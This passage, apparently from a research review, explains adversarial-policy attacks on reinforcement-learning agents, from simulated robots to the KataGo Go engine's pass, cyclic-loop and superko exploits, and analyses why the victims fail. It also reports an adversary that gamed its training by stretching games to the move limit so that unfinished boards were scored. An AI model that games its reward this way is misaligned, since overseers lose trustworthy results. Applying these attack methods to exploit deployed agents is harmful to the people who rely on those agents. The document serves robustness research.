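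The 86% figure comes from the best of five training runs. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran the same method eight times on the You Shall Not Pass victim and got an average win rate only slightly above 50%. They attributed the gap to reinforcement learning's strong dependence on its random starting point. An attacker needs only one good run, so the best result is a fair measure of how weak the victim is, but the average is a better guide to how easily an attacker can find such an opponent.

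### Hiding the opponent from the victim

A robot lying on the ground might win simply because it is in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" copy of each victim, which always received the same values for its opponent's position, taken from a typical start of a game. The copy was otherwise identical and faced the same adversary. The runner's win rates in You Shall Not Pass were as follows.

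| Opponent | Runner that sees its opponent | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker from self-play | 53% | 22% |
| Adversary | 14% | 99% |

Masking the numbers that describe its opponent hurts the runner against a normal blocker but almost completely protects it from the adversary. The other games show a similar trend. The adversary physically obstructs the masked runner just as much, so nearly all the harm must come from how the runner responds to the numbers that describe its opponent.

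This is good evidence that the attack works through the opponent's position as the runner observes it, but it does not identify the cause. Masking gives the runner a familiar input at every step, which removes any problem with the opponent's position at once. The unmasked runner may be too sensitive to small changes in the position values, may have learned a wrong rule about them, or may never have met anything like the adversary in training.

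The table shows that the opponent's position is useful in ordinary games but harmful under attack. Ilyas and colleagues found similarly useful but fragile features in images, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that their runner may depend on features of this kind. The resemblance is only partial, because the fragile patterns in images are invisible to people, whereas any good runner would watch where the blocker is. An ideal Bayesian agent, which weighs all its evidence correctly, never expects to do worse by receiving more information. The runner does worse when it can see an attacking blocker, so the fault lies in how it uses the information.

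### Strange opponents that are not trying to win

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary wins only because it behaves unlike anything the victim met during self-play. They used two other strange opponents, one that takes random actions and one that applies no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, but between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend.

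You Shall Not Pass gives the clearest result. A robot that applies no force should end up on the ground, much as the adversary does, but the runner gets past it almost every time, so the adversary's particular positions and movements matter. The test is less informative in Sumo Humans, because a humanoid that cannot stay upright loses before it has much chance to affect its opponent. The high figures for Kick and Defend are ambiguous because a motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score. The kicker may often miss whatever the goalkeeper does, or any strange goalkeeper may disturb it.

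Gleave and colleagues concluded that most of the victims are robust to unfamiliar observations unless someone has optimised those observations against them. This matches Kos and Song's Pong experiments, in which random noise did far less harm than crafted changes of the same size. However, two strange opponents are a very small sample. A victim could cope with most unfamiliar situations and still fail badly in a few, and training an adversary is a way of searching for those few. So the experiment shows that not every gap in training coverage is enough to defeat the victim, but the adversary may still work by finding particular gaps.

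### Activity inside the victim's network

To see how the victims' networks responded, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 internal values at each time step, over 20,000 steps of play against each opponent. They fitted a density model, a mixture of 20 bell-shaped distributions, to the values recorded against one normal opponent. The model estimates how likely any new pattern of activity would be in games against that opponent.

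The adversary produced the least likely patterns. Other self-play opponents mostly produced patterns almost as likely as those from further games against the first opponent. In a two-dimensional map of the activity in one Kick and Defend victim, the patterns were most spread out against the adversary, less so against a random opponent, and least against a normal one.

These results show that the adversary causes unusual patterns in the network, but not that those patterns cause the loss. The random opponent caused patterns only slightly more likely than the adversary's, yet it hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even self-play opponents caused patterns as unlikely as the random opponent's. A density model measures how rare a pattern is, and many rare patterns evidently still lead to good actions.

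### Humanoids against ants

Some theories of adversarial examples predict that classifiers with more inputs are easier to attack, and Gleave and colleagues expected the same to hold for agents. They counted the input values that the adversary controls, which number 24 in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. The adversaries won much less often in Sumo Ants, as predicted.

The comparison is a weak test because the two bodies differ in more than the number of inputs. An ant has four legs and is probably harder to topple, which matters in a game that ends when someone falls. The ant victims also control different joints and learned different ways of fighting. Isolating the effect of the number of inputs would require keeping the same bodies and training victims that see more or fewer of their opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues tested a masked runner, which gets no live information about its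 opponent, but nothing between that and full observation.

The difference is also small for a test of the linear account, under which going from 15 inputs to 24 would increase the combined effect of many small changes by a factor of only 1.6. The Atari agents in the experiments by Huang and colleagues had more than a thousand times as many inputs. The adversary also cannot set its 24 values independently, since they describe joints of a single body, and it does not need to accumulate tiny changes when the rules let it change each value by a large amount.

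### A robot that freezes when a bystander loiters

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the attack with far fewer inputs. A simulated robot has to load two boxes onto a cart while a simulated human moves about on the other side of a road. Neither can cross the road, so the human affects the robot only by being seen. The robot observes the coordinates of both agents, both boxes and the cart, plus the number of boxes each agent holds. Only three of these 12 numbers describe the human.

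Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO for 800,000 steps each, alongside a simulated human that took random actions. The robot earned 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for delivering it, up to a total of 6, and lost 0.005 points per step for up to 500 steps. All five robots scored close to the maximum with the random human. Lim and Soh then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. Robots did badly against at least one of their adversaries, with average scores falling by as much as 126% (the time penalty can push a score below zero). Typically, the human stayed in a small area near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and never moved again.

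The attack therefore does not need a large number of inputs, which undermines the idea that high dimension makes adversarial policies possible. The number of inputs may still have an effect, since Lim and Soh did not vary it. The robot also received the exact state of its world, so the failure cannot come from difficulty interpreting a complex image. Some adversaries worked on robots they had not trained against. One robot's score fell by 6.05 points against an adversary trained on a different robot, and another robot did worse against such an adversary than against the one trained on it.

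Lim and Soh also changed the training data by having the human walk in one random direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, instead of choosing a new random action at every step. The human then covered much more of its side of the map. Robots trained alongside this human no longer showed the weakness and averaged at least 5.27 against every adversary. The input weights for the human's position had not shrunk to zero, so the robots had not simply learned to ignore the human at the first layer. Lim and Soh suggest that the robots learned to respond correctly wherever the human went because they had seen it in many more places.

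This is the most direct evidence that a gap in coverage can cause such failures, because widening the coverage made the failure disappear. But it comes from one small task with small networks, and Lim and Soh call their explanation a hypothesis. They also do not say whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots. If they reused the old adversaries, the robots might still be vulnerable to a human that stands somewhere else.

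The experiment also counts against one general explanation of adversarial policies. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a study of attacks on teams of agents, attributes these policies to self-play, which can fail to reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. That explanation may well apply to the wrestling and football robots, but Lim and Soh's robots trained without an opponent.

### Bystanders with no part in the game

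The human on the road in Lim and Soh's world cannot get in the way at all, so this setup separates confusing the victim from physically obstructing it more cleanly than masking does. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) goes further by removing the attacker's body, so the attacker can only add a message to what the victim observes. The message depends only on the state of the world, cannot hide anything the victim would otherwise see, and does not affect the rewards or what happens next. The aim was to show that such an attacker can still control the victim. If it can, the control must come entirely from how the victim processes an input it could safely ignore.

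Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea in two busier settings, a driving simulator and the strategy video game StarCraft II. They trained neutral bystanders to make a victim fail at a task that the bystanders take no part in. In StarCraft II, the victim controls one or more units in a battle against the computer, and the bystanders do no direct damage to those units.

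The attacks cut the victim's win rate in StarCraft II from 100% to 4% with one soldier on each side, and from 96% to zero with a mixed force of ten units on each side. They cut the victims' success rate from 100% to 12% on a simulated highway and from 72% to 28% at a simulated intersection.

However, these figures do not show how much of the damage comes from confusion. Peng and colleagues rewarded the bystanders for harming the victim and for delaying its task. Their examples of failure on the road include collisions, which a car can cause without confusing anyone. In StarCraft II, units that never attack could still delay an army by standing in its way. Peng and colleagues report no test with a masked victim, which would have helped to separate these effects. Much like the robots that froze in Lim and Soh's experiment, the StarCraft II victims had trained among bystanders that moved at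 random, so narrow training coverage may have contributed here too.

### Adding methods from perturbation attacks

Most adversarial policies train with no instruction to keep their effect on the victim's input small. Wu and colleagues added something close to that instruction. At each step, their method compares the victim's next observation o and action a with the observation ô and action â that would follow if the adversary acted differently. Alongside winning, the adversary tries to maximise

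‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖

Wu and colleagues' attack rewards the opponent for causing a large change in the victim's action with a small change in the victim's observations. They assumed that the attacker can see the victim's observations and actions but not the inside of its network, so they trained two more networks to predict how the victim would respond.

The adversary trained with the new term won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with about 50% for the original method, and 100% compared with 90% in a simulated version of Pong. The win rate rose only when the term's weight varied with how strongly the adversary's position was influencing the victim at that moment. It stayed at about 50% when the weight was constant throughout the game, and fell to about 40% when the weights were based on random estimates of this influence.

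The improvement doesn't necessarily show that the runner is sensitive to small changes, as image classifiers are. The extra term penalizes large changes but doesn't limit them, so the adversary can still move far from anything the victim knows if that helps it win. The term also compares two possible moves by the adversary within the same attack, not the attack with a normal game that the victim plays correctly. Wu and colleagues do not report how large the changes were, so it's hard to tell how much of the success came from small ones.

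Attacks on classifiers usually work better when the attacker can see inside the network, so Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, let their adversary see the victim's internal state during play. They tested this in a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. Adversaries that saw the activity in the victim's last layer did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million.

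This shows that a victim's internal activity contains information that helps an attacker, as it does in classifiers, but this finding is less useful for explaining why the victim is weak. In football, knowing what the opponent is about to do would help any player, and Casper and colleagues gave two of their four types of adversary the victim's planned actions for that reason. They counted any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, whether it wins by confusing the victim or by playing well.

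### How these attacks compare with perturbation attacks

The two kinds of attack are most alike in that both use optimisation against a fixed network to find inputs that do far more harm than random ones. These inputs also produce unusual activity inside the network. The robots' networks showed unlikely activation patterns, and Gorton and Lewis found that attacked images activated many more features than clean ones. Some attacks on the simulated robots transferred to other victims, as many attacks on classifiers do.

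The main difference from a perturbation attack is that an adversarial policy does not have to stay close to a reference input. A successful perturbation attack proves that the network's output changes sharply between two nearby inputs. But an adversary lying on the ground is very different from any blocker the runner faced in training, so the runner's network could respond smoothly to its input and still be wrong throughout that unfamiliar region. None of the robot experiments rules this out.

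The correct answer is also harder to determine. A perturbation attack by definition leaves it unchanged, but in You Shall Not Pass the best action can depend on where the blocker is. Lim and Soh's task is an intermediate case, because the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged but does not keep the change in the input small. The human cannot affect anything, so the robot's best action is the same however far the human walks.

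*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, classifies adversarial policies as attacks on the environment's dynamics (how one state leads to the next) rather than on the victim's observations. This accurately describes what the attacker controls. But the masked runner shows that the damage in You Shall Not Pass happens almost entirely through the victim's observations, so the attack is closer to the Atari experiments than the classification suggests.

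Replaying games that the adversary wins, with the positions the victim sees shifted by a small random amount, could help to decide between input sensitivity and a gap in coverage. If the victim recovered, its errors would be narrow, like the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found in classifiers. If it kept falling over, it would be misjudging a whole region of situations. Without that test, the evidence favours a gap in coverage, mainly because some robots recovered once their training included a human who walked further. All of these victims also acted directly on their network's output, without a search that might have caught a mistake.

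## How the exploits against Go engines were found and how well they work

KataGo should be harder to exploit than the simulated robots for two reasons. It plays better than any human once its search examines about 128 positions per move, and the search gives it a chance to catch a mistake before making it. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. They found two exploits, and Tseng and colleagues later found a third. Each causes KataGo to make a different kind of mistake, and the amount of search needed to prevent the mistake varies greatly.

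### Training against a frozen engine

The attack adapts AlphaZero's training method. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It trains only on positions where it is its own turn to move, because training on KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search also works differently. When an ordinary engine looks ahead, it assumes that the opponent chooses moves as it would itself. This would be a bad assumption here, since the aim is to find moves that KataGo answers wrongly. Wang and colleagues therefore let the search consult KataGo's network:

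1. At a position where the adversary is to move, the search picks the next move with much the same formula that KataGo uses, but with estimates from the adversary's own network.
2. At a position where KataGo is to move, the search shows the board to KataGo's network and draws a reply at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy head.
3. The averages that guide the search count only positions where the adversary is to move and positions where the game has ended.
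4. After 600 visits, the adversary chooses its move in the same way as KataGo.

This models a version of KataGo that does no search, so it underestimates an opponent that does. A more exact variant runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the computation the adversary needs by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues used it only for smaller tests.

The attacker has no access to KataGo's weights, so the adversary starts from random weights and at first loses almost every game. It can still learn from these losses because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end. To make early wins possible, Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The adversary first faced an early version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one when its win rate passed a threshold, initially 50%. In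 the longer of their two main training runs, the curriculum then kept increasing the strongest version's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The adversary's network is also much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network at the time, so the adversary is unlikely to win by being the better player.

### Ending the game too early

The first adversary trained only against versions of KataGo that did no search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest version without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 data-centre GPU, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

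This adversary secures a territory in one corner and leaves some stones scattered through the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary gets points for its corner, but KataGo gets none for the area around the scattered stones because the computer scoring rules leave dead stones on the board. KataGo could have won by playing on and capturing those stones.

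Wang and colleagues looked at 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and the network predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points. KataGo was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's small network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can evaluate these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because such games look very different from the ones it trained on. The adversary's network did train on such games, so its accuracy is consistent with this conjecture but does not prove it.

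Some versions of KataGo could be beaten without training an adversary. An older version without search lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. By contrast, in the perturbation attacks on Atari agents and the attacks on most of the simulated robots, random changes or random opponents did far less harm than optimised ones. The strongest version of KataGo was harder to beat with simple methods. The best scripted attack, which played random moves around the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White but almost none as Black. Its wins usually came from the extra points White receives for moving second. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

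### Was it only a scoring technicality?

Some people suggested that KataGo was passing as a sensible human would, since it would win easily under human scoring. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass more like a human.

Wang and colleagues replied that these settings were off in their tests. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as input, and KataGo lost under the ruleset its operators had selected, which was the most common of the many it had trained under.

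This reply shows that KataGo made a real error, since its value head predicted a large win where the rules gave a loss. However, KataGo trained on many rulesets, and this one, though the most common, made up a small share of the data. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated a few percent, or 10% to 20% if one ignores differences that shouldn't matter here. An exploit that depends on a scoring convention is also weak evidence about how well KataGo evaluates the stones themselves.

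Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside territory that was certain to remain its own. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, which confirms that it had been winning through early passes. The patch hardly affected KataGo's strength, as the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

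The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version and found the cyclic exploit. It wins by capturing stones, so the scoring objection does not apply.

### Building a loop and capturing it

The second adversary took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train, or about 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated for training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later used a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10%. Much of the adversary's computation went to the last stages of the curriculum, when KataGo was searching heavily. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had.

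A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, examined games from different points in training. At first, the adversary won through captures that followed no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, it got KataGo to build one very large group with few liberties, and surrounded that group with stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, most of the adversary's attacks involved cyclic groups. It consistently beat KataGo with heavy search only towards the end of training, at around 500 million steps, when it set up captures further in advance.

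Wang and colleagues did not design the adversary to build loops, and they learned of this weakness only after the training. They describe in detail one game in which the adversary, playing White, beat the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits.

The adversary played poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human in KataGo's place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began a tactic it uses in many games, which left it with a square group of four stones that would normally count as dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and let KataGo take the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often leaves moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

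At move 74, the adversary started using the "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, while KataGo connected them into a loop. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the moves to save it. After move 189, the loop could not be saved, and KataGo had no chance of recovering in the 109 moves that followed.

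In the adversary's wins, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. On average, KataGo predicts the result much worse than in self-play for most of the game, and comes close to its self-play level only in the last 40 to 50 moves. The network thus misjudges a long sequence of different positions, whereas a perturbation attack can succeed with a single misjudged input.

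The attack is also risky because the adversary gives up most of the board to set it up. The *Cyclic attack* page of the *Adversarial policies in Go* website shows ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### Giving away two stones

Tseng and colleagues found the third exploit in a KataGo network from December 2023, which had trained for a year on positions from the cyclic attack. To encourage a new attack, they started from an early copy of Wang and colleagues' second adversary, saved before it had learned to build loops. They trained it against KataGo at 4 to 512 visits. The final adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with about 6% as much computation as KataGo.

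During training, this adversary learned to exploit the training setup by prolonging many games until they reached a limit on the number of moves, when the training program would score the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it might be credited with wins in games it would lose if play continued. They first counted such games as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%, and then penalized them more heavily than any normal defeat, which reduced it to zero.

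The exploit they eventually found depends on a rule that prevents endless repetition. Under positional superko, a player may not make a move that recreates any earlier arrangement of the whole board. The exploit proceeds as follows:

1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own where both can be captured, for no benefit.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one stone.
3. KataGo would normally capture that one stone in return, but this would restore the board to how it looked before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
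4. The adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye, which brings a group that should have died back to life.

The website's page on this attack, *Positional adversarial training*, describes a game in which KataGo played White. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and did so repeatedly over the following moves. At move 263 the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board, which meant that if KataGo offered two stones there again, the adversary's whole group would be saved. KataGo did so at move 344, the adversary captured the stones at move 345, and the group was alive after move 347. KataGo still appeared to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

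This error differs from misjudging whether a large group will survive. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule.

The gift exploit is also harder for people to use. Pelrine beat KataGo with it when KataGo had only one visit, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The players produced the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones. The website's hypothesis is that the rest of the board must also be balanced so that KataGo's search neither prefers a move elsewhere nor examines the gift closely enough to find its result.

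The adversary also had limited success against other versions of KataGo. Wu found that older networks also misjudge the positions this adversary creates. He thought it more likely that the adversary had specialised in steering the December 2023 network into such positions than that the weakness was new. If so, the error is more widespread than the adversary's win rates suggest.

### How much search helps

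The three exploits respond very differently when KataGo examines more positions. The pass exploit disappears quickly. At 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games, or 88% if it used the more exact model of KataGo's search. At 32 visits, it could no longer win. The gift exploit works at 512 visits but its win rate falls sharply with more search. The cyclic exploit survives at levels of search that are too slow for practical use, as Wang and colleagues found:

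| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| No search | Original | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 72% | 50 |

The results for the original version matter because the patch created a weakness of its own. The patched KataGo has to move even in positions where neither player should. Another adversary learned to win by exploiting this, which works only against the patched version, while the cyclic adversary beats both versions.

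With only 50 games, the last two win rates could each be off by more than ten percentage points, so the drop from 82% to 72% may be due to chance. The drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance, so more search helps the engine. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The win rates also understate how often KataGo reaches a lost position. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those nine, the adversary had a winning position and then made a mistake, such as failing to capture the loop in time. So KataGo had reached a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games. The adversary made these mistakes partly because it modeled KataGo as not searching. With the more exact model, it found the right move in all five positions.

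Search corrects the error slowly because it relies on the same network that makes it. KataGo judges a move mainly by V(c), the value head's average estimate over the positions examined after it. Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every position up to the capture of the loop, and close to zero after it. If a fraction f of the examined positions lies beyond the capture, the average is

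V(c) = 0.99 × (1 − f)

If a move that saves the loop has an average of 0.97, the losing move looks better until f exceeds about 2%. Even 2% is hard to reach because the policy head, which steers the search, learned from games in which such captures hardly ever happened, so it does little to guide the search toward them. If the search does find the capture in one line of play, it turns to KataGo's other replies along that line. The network wrongly rates those as safe too, so the search has to refute them one by one.

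The number of moves before the capture therefore matters. With the pass exploit, the search needs to look only two moves ahead, to KataGo's pass and the adversary's reply, because the game is then over and the search uses the real result instead of the network's estimate. In Wang and colleagues' cyclic games, the capture came later. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the capture in 25 of the adversary's wins at low search and 25 at high search. The average was 6.4 moves at low search and 8.4 at high search, which suggests that the adversary had learned to hide the capture further ahead against high search.

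They also tested how much search KataGo needs to find a winning move. Pelrine selected ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary with 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000. The sample is small, but it shows that search can correct many of these errors with a large but feasible amount of computation.

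The final version of the adversary produces harder positions. Wang and colleagues took five games in which it had beaten KataGo with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits at the last position where KataGo could still have won. A billion visits is about a hundred times more search than engines typically use in tournaments against each other. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five games.

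The adversary does not win by searching more than KataGo. It uses 600 visits per move, even against KataGo with ten million, and Wang and colleagues found that more visits did not help it. The gift adversary uses slightly more visits than its victim's 512, but Tseng and colleagues found that it and two similar adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of games without searching.

### The adversary plays like a beginner

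Wang and colleagues measured the cyclic adversary's strength by having it play more than 2,300 games in a month on KGS, a public Go server. It reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White, and also easily beat the pass adversary.

The adversary's search modeled its human opponents as playing like KataGo, which is a flaw in the test. An adversary with a better model of human play might do better, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it would win many more games, because the existing adversary's attacks carry over poorly even from one version of KataGo to another.

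The best example is a very early KataGo network, far weaker than the version the adversary learned to beat. As the adversary got better at beating the strongest network, it lost more often to the weak one. Pelrine's explanation is that the weak network probably evaluates the dangerous positions no better, but makes more defensive moves when it is ahead. Human beginners often do the same because they can't tell whether a defence is necessary, and sometimes this happens to save a group. The stronger network makes fewer unnecessary defensive moves, which is usually better play but leaves it vulnerable when it evaluates a group incorrectly.

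## Why Go engines misjudge groups that form a loop

The cyclic exploit works because KataGo's network rates a loop of stones as safe when the opponent can already capture it, a danger that even novices can often see. David Wu, who develops KataGo, has proposed a testable explanation. He thinks the network learned a rule for judging groups that works on nearly all shapes but fails on groups that connect back to themselves.

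### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer computes a new value for every point on the board from the values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travels only one point per layer, so a fact about one side of the board takes many layers to reach the other. KataGo's network also has some layers that summarise the whole board at once, but such a summary would not easily record which liberties belong to which group.

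To judge whether a group is safe, the network needs something like a count of its liberties, which may be spread over many stones. Wu suggests that the network passes running totals along the connected stones. At each stone, it takes the total from the western neighbour, adds any liberty of that stone, and passes the new total east, and it does the same in the other directions. If the group is shaped like a line or a tree, every total starts from a dead end, so the network can add the totals arriving at a stone from all sides and get the right count. A loop has no dead ends, so the totals keep travelling around it, and the network can count the same liberties again because nothing marks the ones already included.

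The following numbers are a simplified illustration, not a measurement of KataGo or a position from a game. Take a ring of 12 stones, ignore whatever lies inside it, and give it 3 liberties on the outside, each next to a different stone. Let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let mₜ(i) be the total that stone i passes clockwise after t layers. Then

mₜ(i) = mₜ₋₁(i − 1) + ℓᵢ, with m₀ = 0

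After t layers, the total covers the last t stones around the loop. After 12 layers it has gone around once and is 3, which is correct. It then counts the same stones again, reaching 6 after 24 layers and 9 after 36. In a straight line of 12 stones, the total would never exceed 3, because nothing arrives from beyond the first stone.

Suppose the ring is in a race to capture with enemy stones that have 5 liberties, and neither side has eyes. The group with fewer liberties normally loses such a race, so the ring is lost with its actual 3 liberties but looks safe if they are counted as 9. Counting one eye twice causes the same problem, because a group needs two eyes to live. A real network doesn't do exact arithmetic, so this example shows only the direction of the error, which is that loops look safer than they are. KataGo also overestimates the safety of loops in the games it loses.

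### Why training would leave the mistake in place

Wu, posting as lightvector, gave a shorter version of the hypothesis in *Ars Technica article about go*, a Go forum thread about press coverage of the attack. He estimated that the faulty rule works on more than 99.9% of the data in natural games. Even when the rule fails in theory, the loop is often alive anyway, so the network still gets the right answer.

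Wu estimates that large loops that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A correct rule would have to track which parts of the loop each total already includes. Such a rule would use more of the network's capacity, be harder to learn, and rarely help in training. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around an eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

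The hypothesis therefore combines two of the candidate causes, a wrong rule in the network and a gap in training coverage that lets the rule survive. Wu was over 70% confident that a convolutional network and scarce data are the main reason for the failure, even if the details of his account are wrong.

Wang and colleagues note that a separate hand-written program supplies liberty counts to KataGo's network as part of its input, because engines sometimes overlooked the capture of very large groups. KataGo should therefore not need to count a group's present liberties itself, which complicates the most literal version of Wu's explanation. But a group's survival also depends on the eyes and liberties it can gain in later moves, and the input does not contain those. If Wu is right, the double counting probably affects a learned estimate of survival. His forum post allows for that, since it describes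 a rule for "life and/or group strength" and not only for liberties.

### A doubt about the hypothesis

Wu gave the longer version on the discussion forum LessWrong, in reply to a post about the Go attack. The post's writer thought the hypothesis could not be a complete explanation, because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has interior liberties.

Wu answered that this supports his view. KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large loop and fails when there is one, so the loop must be what matters. He also reported the results of editing positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo still fails when a group surrounds enemy stones and connects back to itself. It correctly evaluates two other types of position, in which the enemy stones are just as surrounded but the surrounding stones do not all connect into one loop. It makes no difference whether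 most of the liberties lie outside the loop or between the loop and the stones inside it.

These were informal tests, and Wu gives no count of the positions he tried. They are good evidence about which shape triggers the error but much weaker evidence about the computation behind it, because a network that had never learned any method for evaluating endangered loops could show the same pattern.

One way to test for double counting would be to vary the length of the loop. In a network with 40 layers, a total could go around a ring of 12 stones three times but could not get around a ring of 60 even once. If double counting is the cause, the overestimate should shrink as loops get longer, provided nothing else about the position changes.

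### Breaking the loop with one stone

To look for the error inside the network, Wang and colleagues took positions that contain a loop and changed each one as little as possible to break it. They changed the colour of one stone or of two adjacent stones, or moved one stone by one intersection. They chose changes that leave the same groups alive, the same best moves and the same player ahead. In a position from one of Pelrine's games against KataGo, changing the colour of one stone moves the score by at most one point, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

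They then compared the network's internal activity on the two boards of each pair, without any search. Each layer they examined produces a set of channels, which are grids with one value for each point on the board. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels stood out, especially two labelled M4 and K15. Breaking the loop changed their values across the entire board, even far from the edited stone. Earlier layers showed no comparable change.

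| Position | Change | Does the loop's status change? | Channels M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few moves available; the group is dead | Colours of marked stones swapped | Yes | Large difference |
| From a human game against KataGo; the group is dead | Colour of one stone swapped | Yes | Large difference |
| Based on a game against the adversary; the group is alive | One stone moved by one point | Yes | Visible but fainter difference |
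| Based on the same game, with the loop already broken | Most recent move swapped | No | No unusual difference |

The last row is a control. A change of similar size that did not alter the loop's status had no unusual effect on the two channels, so they do not react to just any small change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is fainter in the third pair because that group is alive whether or not the loop makes it look alive.

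Wang and colleagues also compared nine versions of KataGo from different stages of training. The last two had trained on some loop positions, and their activity on a loop position differed from the older versions' mainly from about layer 21 onwards. At layer 26, the retrained network differed from the older one in the same channels that changed when the loop was broken, which is a second piece of evidence linking those channels to the weakness. But because differences appear before layer 26, they warn that the channels may be where the problem has its strongest effect rather than where it starts.

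A channel that changes across the whole board could be carrying a general estimate of who is winning. That estimate would change whenever the network stopped misjudging the loop, so the channels might reflect the error without contributing to it. Changing the channels' values directly and checking whether the evaluation improves would help to settle this. The study is also small, with three pairs and one control, and it does not show running totals travelling along a group as Wu's account predicts. It does confirm that closing the loop triggers the error.

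### A small change that matters because of a shape

These pairs of boards look like perturbation attacks. The boards in each pair differ by one stone out of a possible 361, and their correct evaluations are almost the same, but KataGo's evaluation shifts sharply, so it fails the test for input sensitivity.

The change works for a different reason, though. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single perturbation can fool a classifier on many different images, but no stone has that kind of general effect in Go. Placing the same stone on the same point of another board would usually do nothing, while a stone on some other point can complete a different loop and cause the same error. Two loops in opposite corners may have no stones in common. In each misjudged board, a large group connects back to itself and has no other source of safety. The network's error depends on this property, which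 people can describe in words, and not on where the group is on the board.

The control in the activation study, a small change that had no effect, does not prove this by itself, because random noise also does little to a classifier. Better evidence comes from the first three pairs, where different changes to different boards affected the same two channels, and from Wu's tests, where the error appeared and disappeared with the loop.

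In a perturbation attack, a small change makes the network misjudge an input it had handled correctly, whereas here a small change corrects the network's misjudgment of a position that arises in play. KataGo also keeps misjudging the loop as both players add stones on nearly every move. Its errors therefore aren't confined to a narrow range of inputs that a slight change would leave, unlike the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe in classifiers.

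The fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues are the closest of the explanations for classifiers, since Wu's counting rule would also predict the result well in training. But people cannot see those features in an image as they can see a loop of stones.

### The same mistake in other engines

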